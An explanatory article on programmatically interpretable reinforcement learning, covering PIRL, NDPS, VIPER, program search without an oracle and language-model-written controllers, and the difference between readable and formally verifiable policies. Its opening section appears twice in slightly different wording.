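# Programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning and the limits of verifiable deterministic policies

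## What a policy is, and what it means to write one as a program

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software learns how to act by trial and error, guided only by a numerical score. Training produces a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, which is now usually a neural network. Programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning (PIRL) instead aims to produce a short program that people can read and other software can prove things about. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) introduced the name and the framework. Its main test was a simulated racing car, which this section also uses to explain the vocabulary.

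### A car, a track and a score

The agent is whatever makes the decisions, in this case the car's controller. Everything else (engine, tyres, track) is the environment. At each time step, the controller receives sensor readings and outputs an action, here two numbers, one for acceleration and one for steering. The simulator, TORCS (The Open Racing Car Simulator), then moves the car and returns a reward, a single number that depends on the car's speed, its angle to the track and its distance from the middle of the track. TORCS can supply readings from up to 89 sensors and a camera image. Verma and colleagues used 29 sensors and no camera image, in a practice mode that leaves out race strategy such as pit stops.

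A controller that took the largest reward available at every step would drive badly, because braking before a bend costs speed now and only pays off a moment later. So the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

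The state is everything about the present that affects what happens next. The car's state must include its speed as well as its position, since two cars at the same spot with different speeds will end up in different places. Given the state, knowing the past does not improve the prediction. This is the Markov property, and a decision problem that has it is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function. The effects of an action may be uncertain in an MDP, but the agent always knows which state it is in.

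Real sensors don't report the full state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation. The agent receives an observation instead of the state. Suppose the car's controller reads only engine speed and distance from the middle of the track. Those readings can be identical on a long straight and at the entry to a hairpin, so the same observation can come from two states that require quite different driving.

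### Memory and randomness

A memoryless policy uses only the current observation, while a memoryful one also uses past observations. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same input, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability and samples one. These distinctions are independent, so a policy with or without memory can be either deterministic or stochastic.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot that has to find its way around an office building where many places look alike. Under a memoryless deterministic policy, it does the same thing in every place that looks the same, and in practice such policies tend to get trapped in loops. Randomness helps somewhat, because the robot will at least sometimes pick the right action in a place it cannot tell from another, but it needs memory to act really well.

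Their smallest example has four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot is equally likely to start in any of those three, and it can try to move east or west. A move works nine times out of ten and otherwise goes the opposite way. At either end of the row, a move into the wall leaves the robot where it is. If the robot tries east twice without reaching the goal, its current observation is the same as it was at the start, so a memoryless policy has no new information to act on. A robot that remembers the two attempts can work out that the probability of being in the right-most square has risen from 0.333 to 0.736, and that west is now the better choice.

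### The same job done by a network and by a program

The neural driver that Verma and colleagues trained had three layers of 600 nodes each, plus some smaller layers. In a standard network, each node computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Two fully connected layers of that width have 360,000 weights between them, and no single weight corresponds to anything about driving. Anyone can run the network on a set of readings and see the output, but it is much harder to find out what it would do on all the readings nobody has tried, and inspecting the weights does not help.

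Here, by contrast, is a complete programmatic policy for acceleration from the same paper, with the notation simplified:

```
if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001
then 3.97*(0.44 - RPM) + 0.01*sum(0.44 - RPM) + 48.79*(previous RPM - RPM)
else 3.97*(0.40 - RPM) + 0.01*sum(0.40 - RPM) + 48.79*(previous RPM - RPM)
```

TrackPos is the car's position relative to the track axis, RPM is the scaled engine speed, and the sum runs over the five latest readings. The program ignores the other 27 sensors. Each branch is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard engineering device that pushes a quantity towards a target by combining the current error, the accumulated error and the rate of change. The program aims for an engine speed of 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise.

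When the car is in the middle and the engine reading has been steady at 0.40 for five steps, the three terms are 0.159, 0.002 and 0, and the program outputs a mild push of about 0.16. If the latest reading is still 0.40 but the four before it were 0.39, the last term becomes −0.488 and the output drops to about −0.33. The action changes sign even though the current readings are the same, because the program also uses past readings, which makes it a memoryful policy. It is also deterministic, since the same recent readings always produce the same output.

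### The formal problem

Verma and colleagues start from a POMDP. A history is the sequence $o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{k-1}, o_k$ of observations and actions so far, and a policy is a function $\pi$ that maps each history to an action. $R(\pi)$ stands for the expected return under that policy. (It is an expectation because the environment involves chance, even when the policy does not.) To this they add a sketch $\mathcal{S}$, a grammar supplied by a person that limits which programs the search may consider. If $L(\mathcal{S})$ is the set of programs that the sketch permits, the PIRL problem is to find

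$$e^* = \underset{e \in L(\mathcal{S})}{\arg\max}\; R(e),$$

the permitted program with the highest expected return.

For the car, the sketch permits PID controllers and if-then-else choices between them. The conditions compare weighted sums of the latest sensor readings with zero, and "and" and "or" can join several of them. The constants are left blank, and so are the number of branches and the choice of sensors. That is a fair amount of driving knowledge to put in by hand, and the researchers were open about it: they assumed from the outset that switching between PID controllers would produce well-behaved driving. It also means that $e^*$ is optimal only relative to the sketch. If no good driver fits the grammar, the exact solution to the problem is a bad driver. (Nobody computes the exact solution for the car anyway; the 2018 method trains a neural policy first and then searches for a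 program that imitates it.)

### Readable is not the same as provable

The 2018 paper presents its policies as both interpretable and verifiable, and Verma (2019), in *Verifiable and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning through Program Synthesis*, argued that the two properties together could allow reinforcement learning to be used in safety-critical settings. Interpretability and verifiability are separate claims that need separate evidence, though people tend to mention them together, perhaps because a three-line program is easy both to read and to verify.

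A property is a precise statement about behaviour, such as "whenever the car is in the middle of the track and the engine has been running steadily at some speed below 0.44, the acceleration output is positive." A property is provable if it can be shown to hold for every input in a given set. Formal verification means producing that proof by computer, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. A common tool for this is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that determines whether any values of the variables make a logical formula with arithmetic true. To prove a property, we give the solver its opposite, which here is that the output is zero or less at some steady engine speed $r$ below 0.44. For the program above, the output at a steady speed $r$ is $4.02 \times (0.44 - r)$, which is positive for every $r$ below 0.44. The solver therefore returns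 "unsatisfiable", which proves the property.

This example is simple enough to check by hand. Verma and colleagues used established symbolic techniques to prove somewhat richer properties of their driving programs. They knew of no verifier that could handle their neural driver in a reasonable time. Reluplex, a leading tool at the time, had been tested only on networks at most 300 nodes wide.

"Readable" is much less settled. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020), a survey of the field, found no agreed definition of interpretability. One definition it quotes is the ability to present something in terms a human can understand. Another is whether a user can correctly and efficiently predict what the method will do. We could at least measure the second, by giving people the program and some readings and counting their correct predictions. I suspect the acceleration program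 would get a mixed score.

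## What a policy is, and what it means to write one as a program

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software learns how to act by trial and error, guided only by a numerical score. Training produces a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, which is now usually a neural network. Programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning (PIRL) aims instead to write the policy as a short program that people can read and other software can prove things about. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) introduced the name and the framework. Its main test was a simulated racing car, which this section also uses to explain the vocabulary.

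### A car, a track and a score

The agent is the part that makes decisions, here the car's controller. Everything else (engine, tyres, track) is the environment. At each time step, the controller receives sensor readings and outputs an action, which is two numbers, one for acceleration and one for steering. The simulator then moves the car and returns a reward, a single number that depends on the car's speed, its angle to the track and its distance from the middle. The simulator, TORCS (The Open Racing Car Simulator), can supply readings from up to 89 sensors and a camera image. Verma and colleagues used 29 sensors and no image, in a practice mode that leaves out race strategy such as pit stops.

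A controller that took the largest reward available at every step would drive badly, because braking before a bend costs speed now and only pays off a moment later. So the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

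The state is everything about the present that affects what happens next. The car's state must include its speed as well as its position, since two cars at the same spot with different speeds will end up in different places. Given the state, knowing the past does not improve the prediction. This is the Markov property, and a decision problem that has it is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function. The effects of an action may be uncertain in an MDP, but the agent always knows which state it is in.

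Real sensors don't report the full state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent receives only the observation. Suppose the car's controller reads only engine speed and distance from the middle of the track. Those two readings can be identical on a long straight and at the entry to a hairpin, so the same observation can come from two states that require quite different driving.

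### Memory and randomness

A memoryless policy uses only the current observation, while a memoryful policy also uses past observations. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same input, whereas a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action and draws one at random. A policy can have memory, randomness, both or neither.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot that has to find its way around an office building where many places look alike. A memoryless deterministic policy makes the robot do the same thing in every place that looks the same, and in practice such policies tend to get stuck in loops. Randomness helps somewhat, because the robot will at least sometimes pick the right action in a place it cannot tell from another, but it needs memory to act really well.

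Their smallest example has four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot starts in one of those three with equal probability and can try to move east or west. Each move goes in the intended direction nine times out of ten and in the opposite direction otherwise, and a move into the wall at either end leaves the robot where it is. If the robot tries east twice and does not find the goal, its current observation is the same as at the start, so a memoryless policy has no new information. A robot that remembers both attempts can calculate that its probability of being in the right-most square has risen from 0.333 to 0.736, and that moving west is now more likely to reach the goal.

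### The same job done by a network and by a program

The neural driver that Verma and colleagues trained had three layers of 600 nodes each and some smaller layers. In a standard network, each node computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Two fully connected layers of that width have 360,000 weights between them, and no single weight has a meaning related to driving. It is easy to run the network on one set of readings and see the output, but inspecting the weights does not help with the much harder problem of finding out what the network would do on all the readings that nobody has tried.

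Here, by contrast, is a complete programmatic policy for acceleration from the same paper, in simplified notation:

```
if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001
then 3.97*(0.44 - RPM) + 0.01*sum(0.44 - RPM) + 48.79*(previous RPM - RPM)
else 3.97*(0.40 - RPM) + 0.01*sum(0.40 - RPM) + 48.79*(previous RPM - RPM)
```

TrackPos is the car's position relative to the track axis, RPM is a scaled reading of engine speed, and the sum runs over the five latest readings. The program ignores the other 27 sensors. Each branch is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard engineering tool that pushes a quantity towards a target by combining the current error, the accumulated error and the rate of change. The program therefore aims for a scaled engine speed of 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise.

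When the car is in the middle of the track and the engine reading stays at 0.40 for five steps, the three terms are 0.159, 0.002 and 0, and the output is about 0.16. If the latest reading is still 0.40 but the four before it are 0.39, the last term becomes −0.488 and the output drops to about −0.33. The current readings are the same in both cases, but the action changes sign because the program also uses past readings, which makes it a memoryful policy. It is also deterministic, since the same recent readings always produce the same output.

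### The formal problem

Verma and colleagues start from a POMDP. A history is the sequence $o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{k-1}, o_k$ of observations and actions so far, and a policy is a function $\pi$ that maps each history to an action. $R(\pi)$ stands for the expected return under that policy. (It is an expectation because the environment involves chance, even when the policy does not.) To this they add a sketch $\mathcal{S}$, a grammar, supplied by a person, that limits which programs the search may consider. If $L(\mathcal{S})$ is the set of programs that the sketch permits, the PIRL problem is to find

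$$e^* = \underset{e \in L(\mathcal{S})}{\arg\max}\; R(e),$$

the permitted program with the highest expected return.

For the car, the sketch permits PID controllers and if-then-else choices between them. Each condition compares a weighted sum of the latest sensor readings with zero, or joins several such comparisons with "and" and "or". The sketch leaves open the constants, the number of branches and the choice of sensors. This still requires putting in a fair amount of driving knowledge by hand, because the sketch is based on the assumption that switching between PID controllers gives well-behaved driving. And $e^*$ is optimal only among the programs the sketch allows, so if none of them drives well, even the exact solution drives badly. The 2018 method only approximates that solution, by training a neural policy first and then searching for a program that imitates it.

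### Readable is not the same as provable

The policies in the 2018 paper are meant to be both interpretable and verifiable. In *Verifiable and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning through Program Synthesis*, Verma (2019) argued that this combination could allow reinforcement learning to be used in safety-critical settings. These are separate claims that need separate evidence, though they are easy to confuse because a three-line program tends to do well on both.

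A property is a precise statement about a policy's behaviour, for instance that whenever the car is in the middle of the track and the engine has been running steadily at some speed below 0.44, the acceleration output is positive. Formal verification means proving by computer that a property holds for every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. A common tool for this is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables make a logical formula with arithmetic true. To prove the property above, we give the solver its opposite, that with the car in the middle of the track, the output is zero or less at some steady engine speed $r$ below 0.44. For the program above, the output at a steady speed $r$ is $4.02 \times (0.44 - r)$, which is positive whenever $r$ is below 0.44. No such $r$ exists,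 so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves the property.

Verma and colleagues used established symbolic techniques to prove somewhat richer properties of their driving programs. They could not do the same for their neural driver because, as far as they knew in 2018, no verifier could handle a network of that size in a reasonable time.

The meaning of "readable" is much less settled. In their survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Puiutta and Veith (2020) found no agreed definition of interpretability. One definition they quote requires the ability to present something in terms a human can understand. Another asks whether a user can correctly and efficiently predict the result, which could be measured by giving people the program and some readings and counting their correct answers. The acceleration program might get a mixed score. Its overall plan is clear, but few readers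 would guess without a calculator that a rise of 0.01 in engine speed is enough to flip the sign of the output.

The 2018 paper contains no such test. Verma and colleagues write that the policy language and the sketch characterise what they consider interpretable, so their programs count as readable by definition. They call interpretability "a qualitative metric" that experiments cannot easily demonstrate. Later work has not supplied the test either. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), on programs that choose between scheduling heuristics, discusses interpretability and policy verification under separate headings and leaves studies with human subjects to future work.

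A single policy can also have one of these two qualities without the other. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) converted neural policies into decision trees, which are nested threshold tests with an action at each leaf. They let the trees grow to as many as 1,024 leaves. Every path through such a tree is explicit, and software can go through the leaves one by one, but they say that trees extracted this way often remain too large for people to understand reliably. They therefore prune the trees. In one example on CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, they cut a tree from eight leaves to six without losing performance. They still treat the number of leaves as a proxy for readability, since a larger tree with clearly understandable attributes may be easier to follow than a smaller one, and they too call for user studies.

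### Two limits, and the question they raise

Verma and colleagues note in their conclusion that their experiments used only symbolic inputs, meaning named quantities with a known meaning, such as engine speed. They call perceptual inputs, meaning raw sensor data such as camera pixels, a natural next step that might bring further algorithmic difficulties. They also "only considered deterministic (if memoryful) policies" and made stochastic policies a goal for future work.

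Policies here are deterministic by definition, because a function from histories to actions returns a single action rather than a probability for each one. The restriction to symbolic inputs comes only from the experiments. The formal problem allows images as observations, and the policy language could use a pixel's brightness as easily as an engine speed. But a condition such as "pixel 4,071 is brighter than 0.3" means nothing to a reader, so someone could read the program without understanding it.

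Programs still commonly rely on named inputs. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) presents a CartPole program that reaches the maximum score of 500 with a single if-else test. The test uses a weighted sum of cart position, cart velocity, pole angle and pole angular velocity, all of which the environment supplies directly.

A deterministic program gives one output for each history, so a property can refer to that output directly. Symbolic inputs provide the terms for stating the property, since a solver can work with "engine speed below 0.44" but not with "the picture shows a bend". However, a policy that cannot randomise may do worse where its memory is too short to tell two states apart, or where an opponent can work out its next move. The program also needs something to supply its symbolic inputs. In a car with only a camera, that would probably be a neural network, so the system would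 again depend on weights that nobody can read.

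## How programmatic policies are found

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training software calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the score, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that improves it. This only works if the score changes smoothly in response to small adjustments, and for programs it usually doesn't. Nothing lies halfway between an "if" and a plus sign, so no series of small steps leads from one program structure to another.

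The constants inside a program can be just as hard to tune, because changing them slightly may not give a useful gradient. The acceleration program in the previous section aims for a higher engine speed while the car is within 0.001 of the middle of the track. Suppose we widen that limit to 0.0011. If the car was never between the two limits during a lap, the lap stays exactly the same and the gradient is zero. If it was, the output at that moment jumps by about 0.16 and the rest of the lap changes too.

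Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, point out that gradient descent does work for some policy languages, typically because a gradual blend replaces each hard test until training ends. Languages with loops and internal memory tend to be full of discontinuities, so the only option is to try many programs and keep the better ones.

Trying many programs is slow when each trial is a lap of a race track. Verma and colleagues also found that the return varies irregularly between similar programs, so most programs similar to a good one may perform badly. They therefore trained a neural network first, by ordinary gradient descent, and then looked for a program that copies it.

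### Neurally Directed Program Search

Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS) looks for programs in a very small language with constants, arithmetic and two operations on past readings. `peek(h, i)` returns one reading from the history `h`, so `peek(h, -1)` is the latest reading and `peek(h, -2)` is the one before it. `fold` combines a run of readings into one number, so `fold(+, h)` is their sum. Since the history gets longer as the car drives, `fold` only covers a fixed number of recent readings.

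These operations are enough to build the PID controllers that the sketch asks for:

```
P = peek(target - h, -1)            (current error)
I = fold(+, target - h)             (accumulated error)
D = peek(h, -2) - peek(h, -1)       (rate of change)
controller = c1*P + c2*I + c3*D
program = controller, or: if condition then program else program
```

The acceleration program is one instance of this form. It uses two of the 29 available sensors, TrackPos in the condition and RPM in the controllers. Both branches use the same three coefficients, so the program is effectively one controller with two targets, and the condition selects the target. The steering program that goes with it is a single PID controller with no condition, and it pushes TrackPos towards zero.

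To find such a program, NDPS needs an oracle, which here is the neural driver. It measures how badly a program $e$ imitates the oracle $e_N$ by adding up the differences between their actions over a set $H$ of recorded histories:

$$d(e_N, e) = \sum_{h \in H} \lVert e(h) - e_N(h) \rVert$$

This distance is easier to optimize than the return because it compares the two drivers one action at a time, whereas a bad lap time doesn't show which of several thousand actions caused it. The search then works as follows.

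1. The neural driver completes a lap, and its histories become the first version of $H$.
2. NDPS lists program templates that the sketch allows, with the constants left blank and the shorter templates first. It fits the constants so that each template imitates the oracle, races the closest imitators and starts from the one with the highest reward.
3. The current program drives a lap. For every observation on that lap, the oracle supplies the action it would have taken, and NDPS adds these pairs to $H$.
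4. NDPS cuts pieces out of the current program, regrows them by the rules of the sketch and fits the constants again. It keeps whichever variant is closest to the oracle.
5. The new program drives a lap. If it earns more than its predecessor, the search goes back to step 3. If not, the search stops and returns the predecessor.

NDPS fits the constants with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the distance depends on them and uses the model to choose the next values to try. Verma and colleagues report that the outcome is quite sensitive to the starting program. NDPS uses the reward only to pick the starting point and to decide when to stop. Within each round, it selects the closest imitator, even if another variant would have driven faster.

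Step 3 is called input augmentation. A half-finished steering program may drive towards a wall and need guidance on how to recover. The neural driver never drives towards a wall, so its own laps contain no example of such a recovery. The idea comes from DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an imitation-learning algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011.

### What the lap times show

Verma and colleagues ran NDPS on two tracks, the fairly easy CG-Speedway-1 and the harder Aalborg. They then removed parts of the method one at a time. A dash means that twelve hours of search produced no program that could complete the race.

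| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural oracle | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS with no "if" allowed | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program search with no oracle | 2:07.09 | – |
| NDPS with no input augmentation | – | – |
| NDPS with no sketch | – | – |

Copying the oracle network into this sketch produces a program that is about 13% slower than the network on the easy track and about 45% slower on the hard one.

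Without the sketch, no program finished the track, because programs that drive well are rare among those the language can express. On this evidence, the search depended on the driving knowledge built into the sketch. The oracle mattered less on the easy track, where the search without one still found a program that completed a lap, though in more than twice the time.

The "if" statements saved only 0.04 seconds on CG-Speedway-1, compared with about six seconds on Aalborg. The small saving fits the acceleration program for CG-Speedway-1, which changes its target only within 0.0001 of the middle and so must spend nearly all its time in the "else" branch. It is a little odd that the program has this branch, because NDPS is supposed to prefer the program with fewer "if" statements when two finish within a second of each other. Perhaps the search never found the simpler program in the same run.

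The program also imitates the network fairly loosely. On CG-Speedway-1, the standard deviation of the steering actions was 0.60 for the network and 0.13 for the program, so the program did not reproduce the network's constant jerking of the wheel, which a PID controller can hardly express. The smoother steering may well have been an advantage, since the programs also completed unfamiliar tracks on which the network crashed.

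NDPS did less well on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, although the task is far simpler than racing. Because the task has only two possible actions, an SMT solver can choose the program's constants by looking for values that reproduce the oracle's action on as many recorded histories as possible. The resulting program averaged 183 out of 200, below the 195 at which the task counts as solved. The average was 143 with Bayesian optimisation and 198 for the network.

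### VIPER and the cost of a wrong action

Later the same year, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) described a three-node decision tree, with one test and two leaves, that scored the full 200 on a version of the same task. VIPER, the algorithm that produced the tree, also imitates a neural oracle, but it treats some mistakes as worse than others.

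Plain DAgger can produce decision trees. The current tree plays some games, the oracle labels every state the tree visited with the right action, and a standard tree-growing algorithm trains a new tree on all the labels so far. But DAgger only counts disagreements with the oracle and ignores how much each one matters. In Pong, the video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, the paddle can go almost anywhere while the ball is flying away from it. A tree that has to match the oracle's choices in those moments will use many of its nodes on decisions that don't affect the score.

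VIPER uses two quantities that many deep reinforcement learning methods compute anyway. The value $V(s)$ is the return the oracle expects from state $s$ onwards. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return if the agent takes action $a$ now and the oracle takes over afterwards. So $V(s) - Q(s,a)$ is the price of choosing $a$ in that state. These prices add up exactly. If $\pi$ is the tree and $\pi^*$ the oracle, then over a game of $T$ steps

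$$\text{return}(\pi^*) - \text{return}(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\left[V_t(s_t) - Q_t(s_t, \pi(s_t))\right],$$

where the states $s_t$ are the ones the tree itself visits. If the tree gives up one point of expected return at step 5 and three points at step 12, it finishes four points behind the oracle.

Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show how badly an algorithm can choose a policy if it only counts disagreements with the oracle. An agent stands in a corridor. The best prize lies to the left, but the agent has to turn down at one particular square to reach it, and if it walks past that square it gets nothing. A slightly smaller prize lies at the right-hand end. The algorithm prefers "always go left", which disagrees with the oracle only at the turning but earns zero, to "always go right", which disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly the maximum.

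The exact price depends on the action the tree chooses, which isn't known until the tree exists. VIPER therefore gives each state a weight based on the worst available action:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Before training each tree, VIPER draws a new set of examples from the collected data, with probabilities proportional to these weights, so the sample often includes states in which a mistake could lose the game and rarely includes states in which the choice of action matters little. If the oracle has no Q-values, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the oracle gives each action.

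The weight is cruder than the loss it replaces because it depends on the worst action in each state. In the corridor, if turning down at any other square ends the game, then every square has an equally bad worst action and the weights make no difference. Bastani and colleagues prove that their weighted version of DAgger performs nearly as well as the oracle if it can fit the weighted data well. But the proof requires a kind of online learning algorithm that doesn't exist for decision trees, so it doesn't cover VIPER, which is a heuristic.

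VIPER worked very well on Pong. The tree received the positions and velocities of the ball and paddle as named inputs, while the oracle worked from the screen image. VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, the gap was proportionally wider, at 127 nodes against 3,459. Bastani and colleagues say this is "likely" because VIPER concentrates on the critical states. The weighting is the only difference they describe between the two methods, so it must be responsible in some way, but they did not examine the trees to see how DAgger used its extra nodes.

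Even with weighting, trees are large on some tasks. The tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

### Oracles that adapt, and programs with modes

A fixed oracle may behave in ways that no program in the language can copy, and neither NDPS nor VIPER adjusts the network to make its behaviour easier to express as a program. In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Verma, Le and colleagues proposed PROPEL, which updates the network and the program in turn. It adds a neural correction to the current program, improves the combination by gradient descent, and then finds a new program that imitates the result. Because each round starts from the latest program, the network stays close to behaviour the language can express.

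Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020) also adapted the teacher to the student in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, but they changed the form of the program to a state machine. A state machine has a handful of modes, each with a simple rule for choosing actions and conditions for switching to another mode. For example, a car parked tightly between two others drives forward and to the left in one mode until it is close to the car in front. In another, it reverses to the right until it is close to the car behind. It alternates between the two until there is room to leave, and a last mode straightens it out on the road.

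Halfway through this manoeuvre the car may be in the same place whether it is going forwards or backwards, so the mode records which way it was going. A decision tree whose only input is the current position has no such memory. However, any mode may switch to any other, so four modes have 12 possible switches and ten have 90, which makes complicated behaviour hard to find.

### Searching without an oracle

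Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, objected to all of these restricted forms. Trees can't loop, state machines scale poorly, and NDPS needs a hand-designed template for each task. They wanted to use the reward alone to find ordinary programs with loops.

LEAPS was tested on Karel, a teaching language in which a robot walks around a grid, senses walls and picks up or puts down markers. The system first generates 50,000 random programs unrelated to any particular task. It then trains one neural network to compress each program into a list of numbers and another to turn the numbers back into a program. Training compares what the programs do as well as how they are written, so that "repeat twice: move" ends up close to "move, move". The result is a continuous space in which nearby points should correspond to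 programs that behave alike.

Given a task, LEAPS picks random points in this space, decodes them into programs and runs them. It averages the points whose programs earned the most reward, samples again around that average and repeats. On a task where the robot has to climb a staircase, LEAPS scored a perfect 1.00 and VIPER 0.02. A short loop is enough to climb stairs, and VIPER's trees don't have loops. VIPER's trees also learn from a teacher that was itself poor at several of these tasks, and they can't be expected to do much better than it did. On another task, where the robot has to pick up a marker from every square, LEAPS scored 0.45, behind VIPER at 0.51 and a neural policy at 0.90. The program that Trivedi and colleagues wrote by hand for this task is longer and more complicated than most of the random programs that LEAPS learned from.

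They also asked people to read and repair some of the weaker programs. Three edits raised the reward by 97% on average, and five edits by 125%. It is hard to improve a program without understanding at least some of it, so this is some evidence that the programs are readable, though it isn't the prediction test that would settle the question. The experiment seems to have been tiny, since the acknowledgements mention only three participants.

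The learned space turned out to be unnecessary for these tasks. Carvalho and colleagues tried hill climbing, one of the simplest search methods, directly on the text of the programs. The search starts with a random program and makes 250 variants, each by replacing a random piece with a new one generated from the grammar. It moves to a better variant if it finds one and otherwise restarts from another random program, up to a total of a million program evaluations.

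Hill climbing scored 1.00 on all six of the original Karel tasks. On each of four harder tasks, it matched or beat LEAPS and its successor, HPRL. In one of these, the robot earns half the reward for picking up a marker that opens a second room and half for reaching a goal inside it. LEAPS and HPRL both scored 0.50, while hill climbing averaged 0.84. Carvalho and colleagues checked that better programs did exist in the learned space, so the search had failed to reach them. When they ran hill climbing in both spaces from 10,000 starting points, it was more likely to get stuck in the learned one.

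Search without an oracle did badly in the racing experiments, but racing is a very different problem from Karel. Karel programs contain no real-valued constants, only whole numbers from 0 to 19, and running one on a small grid takes so little compute that a search can do it a million times. A PID controller with the right structure but the wrong coefficients will crash, and each test can take most of a lap to show this. The results suggest that an oracle is worth having when trials take a lot of time or compute, or when the constants matter. They also suggest that a method for small discrete languages should at least have to beat hill climbing to count as an advance.

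*Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) did not run that comparison. It treats writing a program as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is a half-finished program, an action applies one grammar rule to an unfinished part, and the reward is given only after the completed program has run. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns to choose the rules by training on the 50,000 programs that Trivedi and colleagues generated. It then tried between 28 and 63 different programs per task, compared with 295 to 30,278 for LEAPS, and did at least as well as LEAPS on five of the six original tasks. These counts exclude the training programs, and the transformer's scores are reported without any measure of spread. On the task of picking up every marker, the transformer scored 0.66 out of a maximum of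 1.1, so hill climbing is probably still ahead where evaluations take little compute.

### Language models that write the controller

Large language models are trained on a lot of control code, so they can propose program structures without a sketch or an oracle, but they are much worse at choosing numbers. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to propose the structure and gradient-free optimization to set the numbers, much as NDPS handles templates and constants separately.

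The system prompts a language model to write an improved Python program, given a description of the task and two of the best programs so far. It then replaces every number in the new program with a parameter. An optimiser tunes these parameters over 100 rounds. In each round, it changes them at random, simulates the robot and keeps the change if the reward went up. The system stores good programs in a database and draws examples from it for later prompts. The language model had only 7 billion parameters, and everything ran on two consumer graphics cards.

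| Task | Language model alone | With tuned constants |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 533 | 591 |
| Ball in cup | 575 | 755 |
| Cheetah | 159.1 | 252 |
| Quadruped | 62.1 | 181.3 |
| Unitree A1 (a four-legged robot) | 33.8 | 152.5 |

The highest possible score is 1,000 in each case. Both versions had the same amount of time, from two to ten hours depending on the task, so tuning was clearly worth the effort, especially for the legged robots. All five of the best programs are shorter than 35 lines. The one for the pendulum, whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, is a pleasure to read (notation simplified):

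```
if |angle| > pi/6.512
then push = sign(speed)
else push = 9.437*sin(angle) - 2.746*speed
```

When the pendulum is more than about 28 degrees from upright, the program pushes in the direction the pendulum is already moving, which builds up the swing. When the pendulum is closer to upright, the program switches to a gentler rule that balances it.

The other programs are harder to trust. The ball-in-cup program checks whether the distance between ball and cup is greater than −12.071. A distance can't be negative, so the check always passes and could be deleted. In the cheetah program, a comment labels the first eight inputs as positions, but a few lines later the code names inputs four to six `vel`, for velocity. A reader who believes the names will misunderstand how the controller works. The language model wrote those names and comments, and their accuracy doesn't affect the reward.

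### Verifiability when the language is all of Python

Bosio and colleagues describe their method as a step towards "interpretable, verifiable, and high-performing controllers", but they report no formal verification, and the method does not guarantee that verification is possible.

In NDPS, the sketch guarantees that any program the search returns will be a finite combination of weighted sums and comparisons over a fixed number of readings, which is the kind of formula that SMT solvers handle well. Decision trees provide the same guarantee. Python allows unlimited loops, calls to outside libraries and random numbers, and no algorithm can decide for every Python program whether it will stop running. When the search is over Python programs, whether a proof is feasible therefore depends on which program the search returns.

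The five printed programs vary in how easily a solver could handle them. The ball-in-cup controller contains only sums, products with constants and absolute values, so a solver could handle it easily and would also expose the useless check. The pendulum controller uses a sine and an arctangent, which are outside the linear arithmetic that these solvers handle best, so a proof would need either a more specialised tool or an approximation with known error.

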